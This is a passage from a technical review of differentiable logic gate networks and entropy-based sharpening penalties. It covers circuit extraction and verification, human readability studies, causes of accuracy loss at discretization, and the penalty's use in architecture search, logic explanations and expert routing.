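Together, the two steps removed only 11% to 13% of the gates. A general circuit optimizer might remove more, since these steps do not merge equivalent gates in different layers. Training also used hard choices throughout and no sharpening loss, so the proportions may differ for a network trained with one. Even so, exact simplification is unlikely to turn tens of thousands of gates into a few dozen.

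Approximate pruning removes more but changes the function. Kresse and colleagues recorded each gate's output on the training images and merged pairs whose outputs were highly correlated. This reduced a 9,000-gate network to about 4,500 gates, with the same accuracy as a 4,500-gate network trained from scratch. Training a small network may therefore be just as good a way to get a small circuit. The pruned circuit also no longer explains the original, so it is the one to test and deploy.

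### Testing the extracted model

The last step is to test the extracted circuit after simplification, not the relaxed network. A circuit with 16 input bits has 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Each additional bit doubles that number, so a circuit that takes a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has about 10^120 possible inputs, too many to try.

For larger circuits, a SAT solver can sometimes replace the exhaustive test. It takes a Boolean formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. If a trusted reference circuit is available, the solver can check a formula that is true exactly when the two circuits disagree. If it proves that no input makes this formula true, the circuits agree on every input.

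When the training examples cover only some of the inputs, the circuit can't be checked against the correct output for every input. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) builds neural networks that match a learned circuit exactly on all Boolean inputs, but stresses that this match does not make the learned rule correct on inputs outside the training data. A sharpened network has the same limitation. Even a perfect conversion can produce a circuit that is wrong on the missing inputs, so some examples must be held out of training for the final test.

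### What inspection makes possible

Many explanations of neural networks, such as a map of the pixels that seem to have mattered, are separate from the network and can be wrong about it. An extracted circuit or program is itself the model that runs. One can trace a decision through it, edit it and prove things about it.

#### Tracing a decision

Wormald and colleagues traced decisions in small logic gate networks that classify handwritten digits. They shrank the networks to two layers of 2,500 gates while keeping accuracy above 90% (91.2% on average). Their algorithm starts at the outputs for one class and follows the wires back to the pixels, switching the sign whenever a path passes through a negation. It then lists the bright and dark pixels that supported the decision.

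For one correctly classified 2, the list had 95 pixels. The network also mistook an 8 for a 2, and the trace showed that dark pixels in the centre had contributed to the error.

To test the lists, Wormald and colleagues changed the listed pixels until the network switched to another class. The average distance needed was 5.9, compared with 12.8 when they followed the gradient and 7.9 in random directions. The comparison supports the claim that the listed pixels matter to the network, but it does not test whether a person who sees them understands the decision.

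#### Reading and editing a program

The one-line pole-balancing program from *DiPRL*, mentioned earlier, is short enough to print in full. Here x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular speed:

push left if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0, otherwise push right

When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is not moving, only the first number, −0.16, and the angle θ matter. The program then pushes left when θ is below −0.024 radians, that is, when the pole leans left by more than about 1.4 degrees. Because of the −0.16, it pushes right when the pole is upright. A reader can remove this asymmetry by setting that number to zero, then rerun the simulation to check whether the score holds up.

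The sign in front of x is harder to understand. When the cart is right of centre, the program becomes more likely to push it further right. That push tips the pole to the left, so the cart then has to move left, back toward the centre, to stay under it. Readers can see every number in the program, but they need to know some physics to understand why this sign is reasonable.

This program is also shorter than those the method usually produces. In the main experiments of *DiPRL*, the final programs for this task had an average depth of 4.67 over three runs (standard deviation 0.47), so a typical program has several conditions, each with its own five numbers.

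#### Proving properties

A SAT solver can also check a circuit for a desired property without a reference circuit. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) uses one to check fairness. A network is fair with respect to ethnicity, for example, if any two people who differ only in ethnicity get the same prediction whenever the network's confidence in either prediction exceeds a threshold. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the output layer. The solver searches over every possible pair of people, not just those in a dataset.

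They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five sets of personal data, with tasks such as predicting income or credit risk. For each network, they searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which it was fair with respect to gender or ethnicity. The search finished within 8 hours for every network on four of the datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, which has the most features, the search ran out of time for most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Enlarging the output layer slowed the solver much more than enlarging the earlier layers.

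A proof of this kind can hold only because no input meets its conditions. Kresse and colleagues found this in a related robustness test, which allowed each numerical feature to change by several steps. On one income dataset, when they allowed four or five steps, the only safe thresholds were so high that no input reached them. They checked for such cases, and anyone repeating the method should do the same.

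The largest of these networks has about 900 gates, while the simplified CIFAR-10 circuits have more than 31,000. The results show that formal checks are practical for small extracted circuits, but not whether they are practical for larger ones.

### Whether people can read the result

Belcak and Wattenhofer call their method "fully explainable". That is reasonable if it means that every wire is visible, but people may still not understand the circuit. The first obstacle is its size. *LILogic Net* (2025) compares earlier logic gate networks for recognizing handwritten digits. The smallest has 18,000 gates and 95.80% accuracy, and the largest has 1.27 million gates and 99.35% accuracy. At ten seconds per gate, reading the smallest would take 50 hours and reading the largest about 3,500. A reader who finished would know what each gate does but probably not why the network recognizes a 7.

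Reading only part of the network helps somewhat. Wormald and colleagues kept just the gates that lead to one class, which cut their network by about 86% but still left roughly 700 gates to read. The full network decides its answer by comparing the scores of all ten classes. The reduced network has only one score, so it applies a fixed threshold instead. Its accuracy at separating one digit from the rest averaged 94.8%, against about 98% for the full network. Precision is more informative, since nine out of ten images belong to other classes, and it averaged only 68.4%. Nearly a third of the images that a reduced network assigned to its digit were of another digit.

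Studies with human readers have used much smaller models. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. They answered questions about a 31-node decision tree that the paper's method had extracted from a larger model of diabetes risk, and about a rule list for the same model. On one question about the tree, 91% answered correctly. This is good evidence that trained readers can follow an extracted model of a few dozen nodes. Unlike the tree's medical features, though, the gates inside a learned circuit have no names.

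A model's readability depends on its form as well as its length. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) varied the number of lines in a set of rules, how often variables recur, and whether terms stand for intermediate concepts. The last of these in particular may make a learned circuit hard to read, because nearly every gate is an intermediate concept whose meaning the reader has to work out.

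*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) says that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly daunting. It also describes an earlier comparison in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else chains, which is the form of the programs in *DiPRL*. In other studies that *Visualizing Rule Sets* reviews, the best format depended on the task. Decision trees worked better than tables for simulating an investment strategy, while structured text worked better than trees for finding specific conditions.

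The evidence is weaker for control programs. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) showed people an image of what a robot car saw and a logic program extracted from its network, then asked which of two steering angles the car would choose. People did better than chance in every condition, which the paper takes as a sign that the programs help. But they could have guessed from the image, so a convincing test would need a second group that sees only the image. The paper describes the study as minimal and calls for more rigorous ones.

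*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that such tests are rare because participants must understand both programming and the program's task, and are hard to recruit. It proposes LINT, a score that uses language models instead, and reports that the score measures interpretability reliably. A program that a language model can interpret may still be hard for a person to understand, so LINT is better suited to ranking many candidate programs than to replacing tests on human readers.

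None of these studies tested circuits or programs from a network trained with a sharpening loss. *DiPRL* leaves human evaluation to future work. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, who specialize in formal explanations, write that logical explanations can be hard to read, so it is not always easy to see how they would be useful in practice.

In a small test, a practitioner can give some readers the extracted model and others only examples of its inputs and outputs, then ask both groups to predict its output on new inputs. The practitioner can also plant an error, such as a swapped wire or a flipped sign, and see whether anyone finds it. This second task matters because, as *DiPRL* warns, people may trust a program too much simply because its syntax is readable, even if nobody has validated its behavior.

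## Finding out why a conversion fails although entropy is low

An extracted model can be poor even when every selection in the network is nearly one-hot. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained logic gate networks in which most neurons, often more than 90%, ended with at least 0.95 of their weight on one option. They report that accuracy still fell systematically when they converted all the neurons at once.

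A useful first check is whether the logged entropy is computed from the weights the network uses. Two options whose logits differ by 4 have an entropy of 0.09 nats at temperature 1 but 0.37 nats at temperature 2. If the network runs at temperature 2 and the logging code leaves the temperature out, the logged entropy is 0.09 nats and the selection looks hard, even though the less likely option still has 12% of the weight.

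### Separating the kinds of gap

A bad circuit can come from bad training as well as from the conversion. Gerlach's *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* separates these causes by comparing four losses: the loss of the trained relaxed network, the loss of the circuit extracted from it, and the lowest losses that any relaxed network and any circuit of the same architecture could reach. In the invented example below, the trained network has a loss of 0.15, the extracted circuit 0.30, the best relaxed network 0.10 and the best circuit 0.20.

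| Gap | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | trained network − best relaxed network | 0.05 |
| Relaxation gap | best relaxed network − best circuit | −0.10 |
| Discretization gap | extracted circuit − trained network | 0.15 |
| Discrete optimality gap | extracted circuit − best circuit | 0.10 |

The discrete optimality gap is the sum of the other three gaps. The relaxation gap is never positive, because every circuit is also a relaxed network with one-hot weights.

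The discrete optimality gap matters most to someone who wants a good circuit, but researchers can usually measure only the discretization gap because nobody knows the best possible losses for a large network. Circuit synthesis is an exception when the examples cover every input and a correct circuit fits in the network. The best circuit then makes no errors, so every error of the extracted circuit counts toward its discrete optimality gap.

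*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) splits the discretization gap further by converting the network in two steps. We first keep only the largest-weight gate in each neuron but still compute its output with the soft formula, such as ab for AND. Kim calls the accuracy lost in this step the selection gap. We then replace the soft formulas with real gates, and the accuracy lost here is the computation gap.

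If the network's inputs are bits, the computation gap is zero, because the soft formulas match the truth tables. With grey-level inputs, a soft AND gate turns 0.6 and 0.7 into 0.42, while a real AND gate that receives the rounded inputs outputs 1. According to Kim, this part of the gap is the same for every training method, so a sharpening loss cannot reduce it. Turning the inputs into bits before training removes it. For example, comparing a brightness of 0.6 with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gives the bits 1, 1 and 0.

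When a network has more kinds of soft parts, one can convert one kind at a time, first the wires, then the gates, then any table entries or thresholds, and measure the accuracy after each step. The result may depend on the order, so it helps to repeat the test in reverse order.

### Overlapping options

A selection can harden on the wrong option because other options with similar outputs split the weight between them. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a weight of 0.4 on the gate that outputs A, 0.3 on the gate that outputs B, and 0.3 on A OR B.

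| A, B | Blend | A | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rounding the blend gives OR, but conversion keeps A because it has the largest single weight.

The entropy penalty makes this worse. The weights have an entropy of 1.089 nats, so the cut-off is 0.337, and OR's weight is below it. At σ = 1, the penalty alone pushes A's logit up by 0.069 and the other two down by 0.035 each.

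The task loss may push the other way. Suppose the task requires OR, all four inputs are equally likely, and the task loss is the mean squared error. By direct calculation, OR gains on A when there is no penalty. Once σ exceeds about 0.65, A's lead over OR grows instead, and at σ = 1 the neuron hardens on A. Its entropy is then close to zero and conversion changes almost nothing, but the gate is wrong on one input in four.

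The symptom is therefore a circuit that performs poorly despite a small discretization gap. The finished network no longer contains any trace of the overlap. Once one gate has more than half the weight, the blend is always within 0.5 of that gate's output, so rounding the blend and taking the largest weight give the same gate.

The test requires a checkpoint from just before the penalty starts. For each neuron, one computes the blend's outputs on the four possible inputs, rounds them, and compares them with the outputs of the largest-weight gate. Where they differ, one can raise the logit of the gate that matches the rounded outputs before switching on the penalty.

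Two wires can also carry the same signal. If a unit gives 0.4 of its weight to a wire carrying signal x and 0.3 to each of two wires carrying signal y, most of its input is y, but the penalty pushes it towards x because that wire has the largest single weight. Merging wires with identical signals before the penalty starts prevents this.

Rüttgers and colleagues avoid overlap between gates by having each neuron store four numbers, one for each possible input pair, instead of 16 weights. This makes the neuron the two-input look-up table from the circuit example, with every entry limited to the range from 0 to 1. Conversion rounds each entry at 0.5. When the inputs are bits, the neuron's output is one of its entries, so no gate is closer to the relaxed neuron on any input than the rounded one. In the example, the entries 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 become OR.

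An entropy penalty for such a neuron would treat each entry as a choice between 0 and 1. It would push 0.6 and 0.7 toward 1, and so move the neuron toward OR. Rüttgers and colleagues did not train with this penalty, so its effect in practice is unknown.

They tested the four-number neurons on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three runs per setting. In convolutional networks of normal depth, four-number neurons and neurons with 16 weights gave about the same accuracy. At five times the depth, the circuits from four-number neurons were more than 1.3 times as accurate as those from 16-weight neurons. The 16-weight networks had been only a few points behind before conversion, so most of the difference arose at conversion.

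In networks without convolutions, the 16-weight version levelled off at about 28% accuracy, even at 20 times the normal depth. There it needed 222,000 training steps to reach its best result, which the four-number version passed after 26,000.

These results don't show how much of the loss came from overlap, because the four-number version also has stronger gradients. One could isolate the effect of overlap by converting a trained 16-weight network twice, once by largest weight and once by rounding each neuron's outputs.

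In the four-number version, each neuron should start close to a gate that passes its first input through, because with an ordinary random start the gradient still shrank to about 10^-16 over 40 layers. Weight decay must also be off, because it pulls parameters toward zero, and a parameter of zero corresponds to an entry of 0.5.

### Many small errors that add up

If a gate has 0.99 of a neuron's weight, conversion changes the neuron's output by at most 0.01 when its inputs stay the same. But a logic gate network scores each class by adding the outputs of a group of neurons. With 1,000 neurons per class, shifts of 0.01 in the same direction change the score by 10. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.3.

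Gerlach proves that such errors can be serious however hard the individual choices are. Suppose a network has to predict a label that is 1 in 64% of cases and 0 otherwise, from inputs that give no information about it. With squared error, the best prediction is 0.64 for every input, which has an expected loss of 0.23. The network has 1,000 neurons, each choosing between the constants 0 and 1, and its prediction is 0.64 times the sum of their outputs.

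Suppose each of a thousand neurons puts a weight of 0.001 on the constant 1 and 0.999 on the constant 0. Their outputs add up to 1, so the relaxed network predicts 0.64, which is the best any network could do. Conversion sets every neuron to 0, so the prediction becomes 0 and the loss rises to 0.64. Setting any one neuron to 1 and the rest to 0 would have kept the prediction at 0.64.

Adding more neurons makes each choice harder without reducing the error.

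| Neurons | Weight on 1 | Entropy of each neuron | Sum of entropies | Loss after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 5.6 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0079 | 7.9 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 10.2 | 0.64 |

The theorem extends this to any loss for which some prediction is worse than the best one by an amount c. For any such loss, Gerlach constructs networks whose relaxed version is optimal and whose neurons become arbitrarily hard as the number of neurons grows, while the discrete optimality gap stays at c. Measuring hardness by another continuous function that is zero at one-hot weights, such as 1 − Σ s_m², would not help.

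The theorem concerns networks that minimize the task loss alone. A summed sharpening loss also penalizes the entropies in the fourth column, so its minimum is a circuit with exactly one neuron at 1. Gradient descent may still fail to reach that circuit, because the penalty pushes every neuron toward the constant 0. A direct calculation for 1,000 identical neurons shows that any σ above about 0.08 drives them all to 0. With a smaller σ, slight differences between the neurons can let one of them grow faster than the rest and reach 1.

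Gerlach's network is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. To test a trained network, we can convert a random 10% of the neurons, then 20%, and so on, and repeat this with several random orders. A steady decline in accuracy suggests that errors are accumulating, while a sudden drop suggests a problem with a particular neuron or layer. Plotting the signed change in each class score shows whether the shifts add up or cancel.

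The remedy is to convert part of the network early so that the rest can adapt to it. Yousefi and colleagues point out that architecture search often retrains a network after conversion, but that logic gate networks can't be retrained this way because their gates have no parameters left to train.

Wang and colleagues convert the convolutional layers one at a time, starting nearest the input. They convert each layer as soon as its average entropy stops changing, so the later layers then train on actual bits instead of blends.

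The order in which layers settle may matter too. Rüttgers and colleagues compared two ways of initializing a network so that every gate is nearly hard from the start. One set every gate close to passing its first input through, and the other set every gate close to either AND or OR. The two did about equally well with 4 or 20 layers, but with 80 layers, only the AND/OR start led to a clear discretization gap. Rüttgers and colleagues attribute this to the pass-through start making the early layers settle first.

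### Finding the choices that matter

How much accuracy drops when a neuron is converted depends on how much its options differ on real data and how strongly the neuron affects the loss. Entropy measures neither, so the neurons with the highest entropy may not be the ones causing the drop. For example, a neuron split evenly between two gates that agree on every image has an entropy of log 2, but converting it changes nothing. Converting a neuron with 0.99 of its weight on one gate can matter more if much of the network depends on it.

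Gerlach describes an ideal rule that uses the task loss instead. It fixes one neuron at a time, choosing the gate that gives the lowest expected loss when the gates of the neurons not yet fixed are drawn at random according to their weights. The resulting circuit's loss is never higher than the average loss of circuits drawn this way. In the example with 1,000 neurons, the rule fixes the first 500 at 0, the next at 1 and the rest at 0, which is the best possible circuit. But a large network has far too many combinations to average over.

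A cheaper estimate comes from the gradient. For neuron i and gate k, the score is

S_i(k) = average of (∂loss/∂a_i) · (a_{i,k} − a_i)

where a_i is the neuron's current output and a_{i,k} is its output if it used only gate k. If a neuron's output would rise from 0.97 to 1 and the gradient is −0.2, the predicted change in loss is −0.006. Ordinary training already computes the gradients, so the score costs little.

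Gerlach compared this score with entropy on CIFAR-10 by fixing one neuron at its largest-weight gate, keeping the rest of the network relaxed, and measuring the change in validation loss. The numbers below are rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities put the neurons in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Compact-S is a small network that follows the design of Wang and colleagues, and TreeLogicNet-S follows the convolutional design of Petersen and colleagues. Each number is an average over five training runs.

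| Layer | Compact-S, entropy | Compact-S, score | TreeLogicNet-S, entropy | TreeLogicNet-S, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The score was a better guide than entropy in every layer, and in the fourth layer entropy was almost useless. These networks were trained without a sharpening loss. Adding one would reduce the differences in entropy between neurons and might change the correlations.

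The score is much less reliable for choosing a gate other than the one with the largest weight. When Gerlach fixed each neuron at its lowest-scoring gate, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was negative in six of the eight layers. The score is a straight-line prediction from the gradient at the neuron's current output, so it works well for the largest-weight gate, which typically moves that output by only about 0.002. The lowest-scoring gate typically moves it by about 0.65, which is too far for the prediction to hold. Limiting the choice to gates that cause small moves seemed to help, but the advantage disappeared when Gerlach chose the gates on one half of the validation data and tested them on the other.

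We can rank the neurons by the score of their largest-weight gate and check the worst ones individually. A gate that looks better should replace the current one only if the measured loss falls on data that wasn't used to choose it. These checks miss interactions between neurons, because each check leaves the other neurons relaxed.

Gerlach also used the score to decide when to fix each neuron during training. This score rule fixes a neuron at its largest-weight gate once the neuron's smoothed score has been negative in three successive checks, 1,000 steps apart. The table compares the final circuits' accuracy under this rule and simpler ones. The Compact networks can replace a neuron's unused gate and wire candidates with new random ones. On Compact-S, Gerlach tried both continuing and stopping this replacement once fixing began.

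| When neurons become fixed | Compact-S, replacement continues | Compact-S, replacement stops | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after training | 64.6% | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Each when its entropy settles | 64.1% | 63.9% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| Layer by layer as entropy settles | 64.1% | 66.0% | 67.7% | 60.6% |
| Each when its score is favourable | 66.3% | 65.9% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
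| All at once during training | 66.4% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 60.5% |

Fixing all the neurons at once during training did about as well as the score rule and beat waiting until the end by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The exact moment mattered little. On Compact-S, with replacement continuing, accuracy was between 66.2% and 66.4% whether it started after 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000 of the 600,000 steps. This rule is therefore worth trying before a more elaborate schedule.

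Some part of the network must have kept learning after the neurons were fixed, or the remaining training steps could not have helped. The most likely candidates are the layers after the convolutions, which Wang and colleagues leave relaxed until the end. Anyone copying the rule may want to check Gerlach's code to see which layers it fixes.

### Soft parts that the entropy does not cover

The reported entropy may also describe only some of a network's soft parts. *DiPRL* gives a clear example from HalfCheetah Hurdle, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to get past hurdles. The method without an entropy penalty reached a normalized structural entropy of 0.004, at which the programs discarded at conversion have less than 0.1% of the weight. Conversion still lowered the average reward from 250 to −849, and further training raised it only to −444.

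The averages are over three runs, with standard deviations between about 480 and 920, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The robot's final distance from the goal changed less, from 0.26 to 0.36, so the converted programs may have moved badly while still getting almost as close to the goal.

The entropy covered only the choice of program. The conditions inside the program were still soft, and its actions were still drawn at random from a normal distribution. During training, a condition with value φ gives its "if" branch a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−φ)), which conversion replaces with a hard threshold at zero. *DiPRL* attributes the drop to the combination of hard thresholds and random actions, but reports no run that changes only one of them.

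Suppose φ is 0.2 and the two branches apply forces of +1 and −1. The relaxed program takes the first branch 55% of the time, so the average force is 0.1. The converted program always applies +1. A robot trained with the average force may fall over when it gets the full force.

Multiplying every coefficient in a condition by the same positive number c tests whether soft conditions contribute to the failure. This makes the relaxed condition harder but leaves the converted program unchanged, because the sign of φ stays the same. With φ = 0.2, the first branch has probability 0.55 at c = 1, 0.88 at c = 10 and almost 1 at c = 100. If the reward falls as c rises, the soft conditions are at least part of the cause. To test the actions, one can run the relaxed program with the mean of each action distribution instead of a random draw.

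If the conditions cause the failure, one can raise c gradually during training so that the rest of the program adapts to harder thresholds. Penalizing the structural entropy more strongly would help little, since it was already almost zero.

*DiPRL* reached an average reward of 724 on this task and presents the result as evidence for its penalty. But the penalty does not act on the conditions, and the structure hardened without it. Part of *DiPRL*'s advantage may come from its longer, single training phase, as on MountainCar.

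The penalty also leaves out the look-up table entries in Belcak and Wattenhofer's circuits, so these entries need a similar test. If accuracy holds when we convert the wires but falls when we round the tables, the entries need their own penalty.

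## Applying the penalty to other kinds of choice

Researchers have also applied the same entropy penalty to choices other than circuit wires and program branches. In architecture search and logic explanations, the choices stay fixed after training, so most of what holds for a logic circuit also applies to them. Routing and attention compute new weights for every input, so low entropy is much weaker evidence that the network is readable.

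### Operations and connections in architecture search

In the DARTS family of architecture-search methods, the relaxed network consists of small graphs called cells. Each cell has 14 connections, each of which blends candidate operations such as convolution and pooling. Conversion keeps the top operation on each connection and normally the top two connections into each node.

This conversion can ruin a network's accuracy. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* reports that an ordinary DARTS network's validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.87% to 10.34% after conversion, about the level of random guessing among ten classes. *DNAD* (2025), on a related search method, suggests that the weights stay soft without a penalty because every operation contributes something to the relaxed network's accuracy, so training keeps all the operations at moderate weights.

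For the operations, *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* uses the plain entropy. The connections need something more, because a one-hot selection would leave each node with a single input. The paper therefore gives each connection into a node a logit β, turns these logits into weights b with a softmax, and adds a term that asks for two survivors:

H(b) + (Σ_{β_i > 0} β_i − 2)²

No logit may exceed 1, so the squared term is zero when two logits are at 1 and the rest are negative. The two terms conflict because two equal weights have an entropy of at least log 2, and minimizing the entropy term would favor dropping one of them.

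To make conversion harder, the paper also kept only 3 to 6 of the 14 connections.

| Connections kept | DARTS, before → after conversion | With entropy terms, before → after | DARTS, error after retraining | With entropy terms, error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.87% → 10.03% | 85.52% → 64.23% | 5.83% | 3.67% |
| 4 | 87.87% → 9.87% | 85.63% → 85.42% | 4.79% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 87.87% → 10.12% | 84.76% → 71.85% | 3.23% | 2.72% |
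| 6 | 87.87% → 9.96% | 84.29% → 64.24% | 2.91% | 2.64% |

The gap nearly vanishes with four connections and is 13 to 21 points otherwise. This is probably because only the four-connection setting keeps exactly one input at each of the cell's four inner nodes, which is the outcome an entropy penalty trains for. With five or six connections, some nodes keep two inputs. With three, conversion has to cut an input that the penalty has hardened. Plain entropy therefore probably won't close the gap when the goal is to keep k options out of n.

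The penalized networks were 2 to 4 points less accurate before conversion. Part of that gap may come from the change of base method, since this comparison, like the earlier one between schedules, is between penalized PC-DARTS and plain DARTS. The retraining errors also come from different base methods, and the architectures found with the entropy terms had 11% to 32% more parameters.

The gap also matters less when the converted network is retrained. With the usual eight connections, the DARTS network's accuracy collapsed to 10.34% on conversion, but architectures found by DARTS reach an error of 2.76% once retrained. A large gap here means only that the relaxed network poorly predicted how its converted version would perform. A logic gate network has nothing to retrain after conversion, so the same gap would make it unusable.

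The penalty can also disturb the search. *The devil is in discretization discrepancy* found that an entropy loss made the entropy of the choices drop suddenly, and that performance on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, fell consistently as the penalty grew stronger. Raising the penalty linearly helped, but the search still converged poorly when the penalty was strong.

Even nearly one-hot choices may be incompatible. He et al. point out this problem in their medical-imaging networks, where each layer picks a pattern of connections that has to match those of neighbouring layers. If one layer sends its output to a node that the next layer ignores, conversion must change one of the two choices, even if both were nearly one-hot. He et al. add a separate loss that penalizes such mismatches. The circuit networks avoid this problem because any unit may take input from any earlier one.

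Later work has mostly tried to loosen the rules for what to keep when converting the relaxed network. *DNAD* criticizes the 2020 method for following DARTS's manual rules and producing only one architecture per search. *FX-DARTS* (2025) drops those rules and puts an entropy loss on the operations feeding each node, to push the relaxed network toward fewer operations without fixing how many to keep.

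### Input concepts in logic explanations

A sharpening loss can also select which inputs a network uses. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) give the network scores between 0 and 1 for concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A separate first layer for each class learns which concepts matter, and the method then produces a logical rule in terms of those concepts.

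The selection has no logits of its own. For each concept j, the layer adds up the absolute values of the weights leaving that concept to get its relevance γ_j. A softmax with temperature τ turns the relevances into weights s_j, and the layer multiplies each concept's score by

s_j / max_k s_k = exp((γ_j − γ_max)/τ)

so the most relevant concept passes through unchanged and the others shrink. The training loss adds σ times the entropy of s for each class.

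Conversion keeps every concept whose multiplier is at least 0.5, which means its relevance is within τ log 2 of the highest. Suppose three concepts have relevances of 4.0, 3.8 and 1.0. At τ = 0.7 their multipliers are 1, 0.75 and 0.01, so conversion keeps two concepts. At τ = 5 they are 1, 0.96 and 0.55, so it keeps all three. The number of concepts in a rule therefore depends on the temperature as well as the penalty.

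Fully minimizing the entropy would leave one concept per class, which is too few for most rules. XOR, for example, requires two. The penalty strengths are therefore tiny, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷, so that the penalty doesn't remove concepts required for the task.

To extract a rule, Barbiero and colleagues round the surviving concepts of each example to 0 or 1 and record the network's rounded answer. Each combination of rounded concepts whose answer is 1 becomes an AND of concepts and negated concepts. The method joins these ANDs with OR, starting with those that cover the most examples, as long as the rule's validation accuracy improves.

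The four test tasks were predicting survival in intensive care, telling electoral democracies from other regimes, telling odd digits from even ones, and identifying 200 bird species. Fidelity is how often the rule agrees with the network on new data, and rule length is the number of terms in it.

| Task | Accuracy, entropy network | Accuracy, standard network | Accuracy, decision tree | Rule length, entropy network | Rule length, tree | Fidelity |
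|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 3.5 | 66.6 | 79.1% |
| Democracies | 94.5% | 94.5% | 85.6% | 3.1 | 30.2 | 90.9% |
| Odd or even | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 50.0 | 47.5 | 99.6% |
| Birds | 93.0% | 93.1% | 81.6% | 3.7 | 45.9 | 99.9% |

On three of the tasks, the rules are short and the network is about as accurate as a standard one. The 50 terms for odd digits are reasonable because the correct rule has to include every digit.

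The rule only approximates the network. The fidelity column shows that the two disagree in about a fifth of cases on the intensive-care task. The network passes graded scores through further layers, whereas the rule uses only the rounded concepts. Someone who wants the guarantees of an extracted circuit has to deploy the rule instead of the network and accept the rule's accuracy.

The rules also change with the training data. Barbiero and colleagues trained on five different splits of each dataset and measured how often the same concepts reappeared. The figure was 100% for digits but only 29% for intensive care, 46% for democracies and 36% for birds. A doctor reading one of the intensive-care rules should not assume its concepts are the ones that matter, because another split would probably have produced different ones.

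The entropy penalty's contribution to the rules' brevity is less clear. On the democracy task, Barbiero and colleagues varied the penalty's strength from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ at three temperatures. Rule length stayed between 1.6 and 3.3 terms with no consistent trend, and accuracy hardly changed. The softmax scaling and the 0.5 cut-off may therefore account for most of the brevity.

A small artificial test is better evidence for the entropy loss. One target was the XOR of two inputs, and two other inputs were irrelevant. Training the selecting layer with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights left one irrelevant input with a multiplier of about 0.99. Replacing this penalty with the entropy loss removed the irrelevant inputs, and the extracted formulas were correct.

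### Routing different inputs to different branches

Some networks send each input through only part of their layers. In a mixture-of-experts network, for example, a gate picks a few of many blocks, called experts, for each input. Routing needs a gate that chooses firmly on every input but picks different branches for different inputs, although such a gate is no use to someone who wants a fixed circuit. The danger is that the gate sends every input to the same branch. With two branches, the entropy of the gate's weights, averaged over inputs, is near zero if this happens and higher if the inputs are split between the branches.

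| Behaviour of the gate | Average entropy | Entropy of the average weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blends both branches equally on every input | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sends half of the inputs to each branch | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sends every input to the same branch | 0 | 0 |

The penalty depends only on the middle column, so the last two rows score equally well. In the last row, however, the routing has collapsed onto one branch, and the other is wasted.

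The penalty can cause this collapse. Suppose that a gate's lead is d(x) = w·x + b and that of ten inputs, six lean toward branch A with a lead of 0.5 and four lean toward branch B by the same amount. Each input pushes the shared bias b toward its own side with a force of 0.1175σ, so the total push is 0.235σ toward A. If only the bias could change, the penalty would keep moving it until all ten inputs went to A. The gate can also harden by increasing w, which sends each input further to its own side, so collapse isn't inevitable. (This is a direct calculation, and it leaves out the task loss.)

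Ordinary training has a similar tendency, because a branch that receives more inputs gets more training, performs better and so attracts still more inputs. Belcak and Wattenhofer write in *Fast Feedforward Networks* (2023) that without added noise, mixture-of-experts networks learn to use only a handful of experts. The usual remedies are noise in the gate and an extra loss that rewards even use of the experts.

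It therefore helps to log the average entropy and the entropy of the average weights, along with the number of inputs that reach each branch. If both entropies fall together, one can delay the sharpening loss or add a bonus for the entropy of the average weights. The bonus has the opposite sign to the sharpening loss, but the two are compatible because the bonus acts on the average over inputs, while the loss acts on each input separately. A strong bonus can do harm when the data don't divide evenly among the branches.

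### The hardening loss in fast feedforward networks

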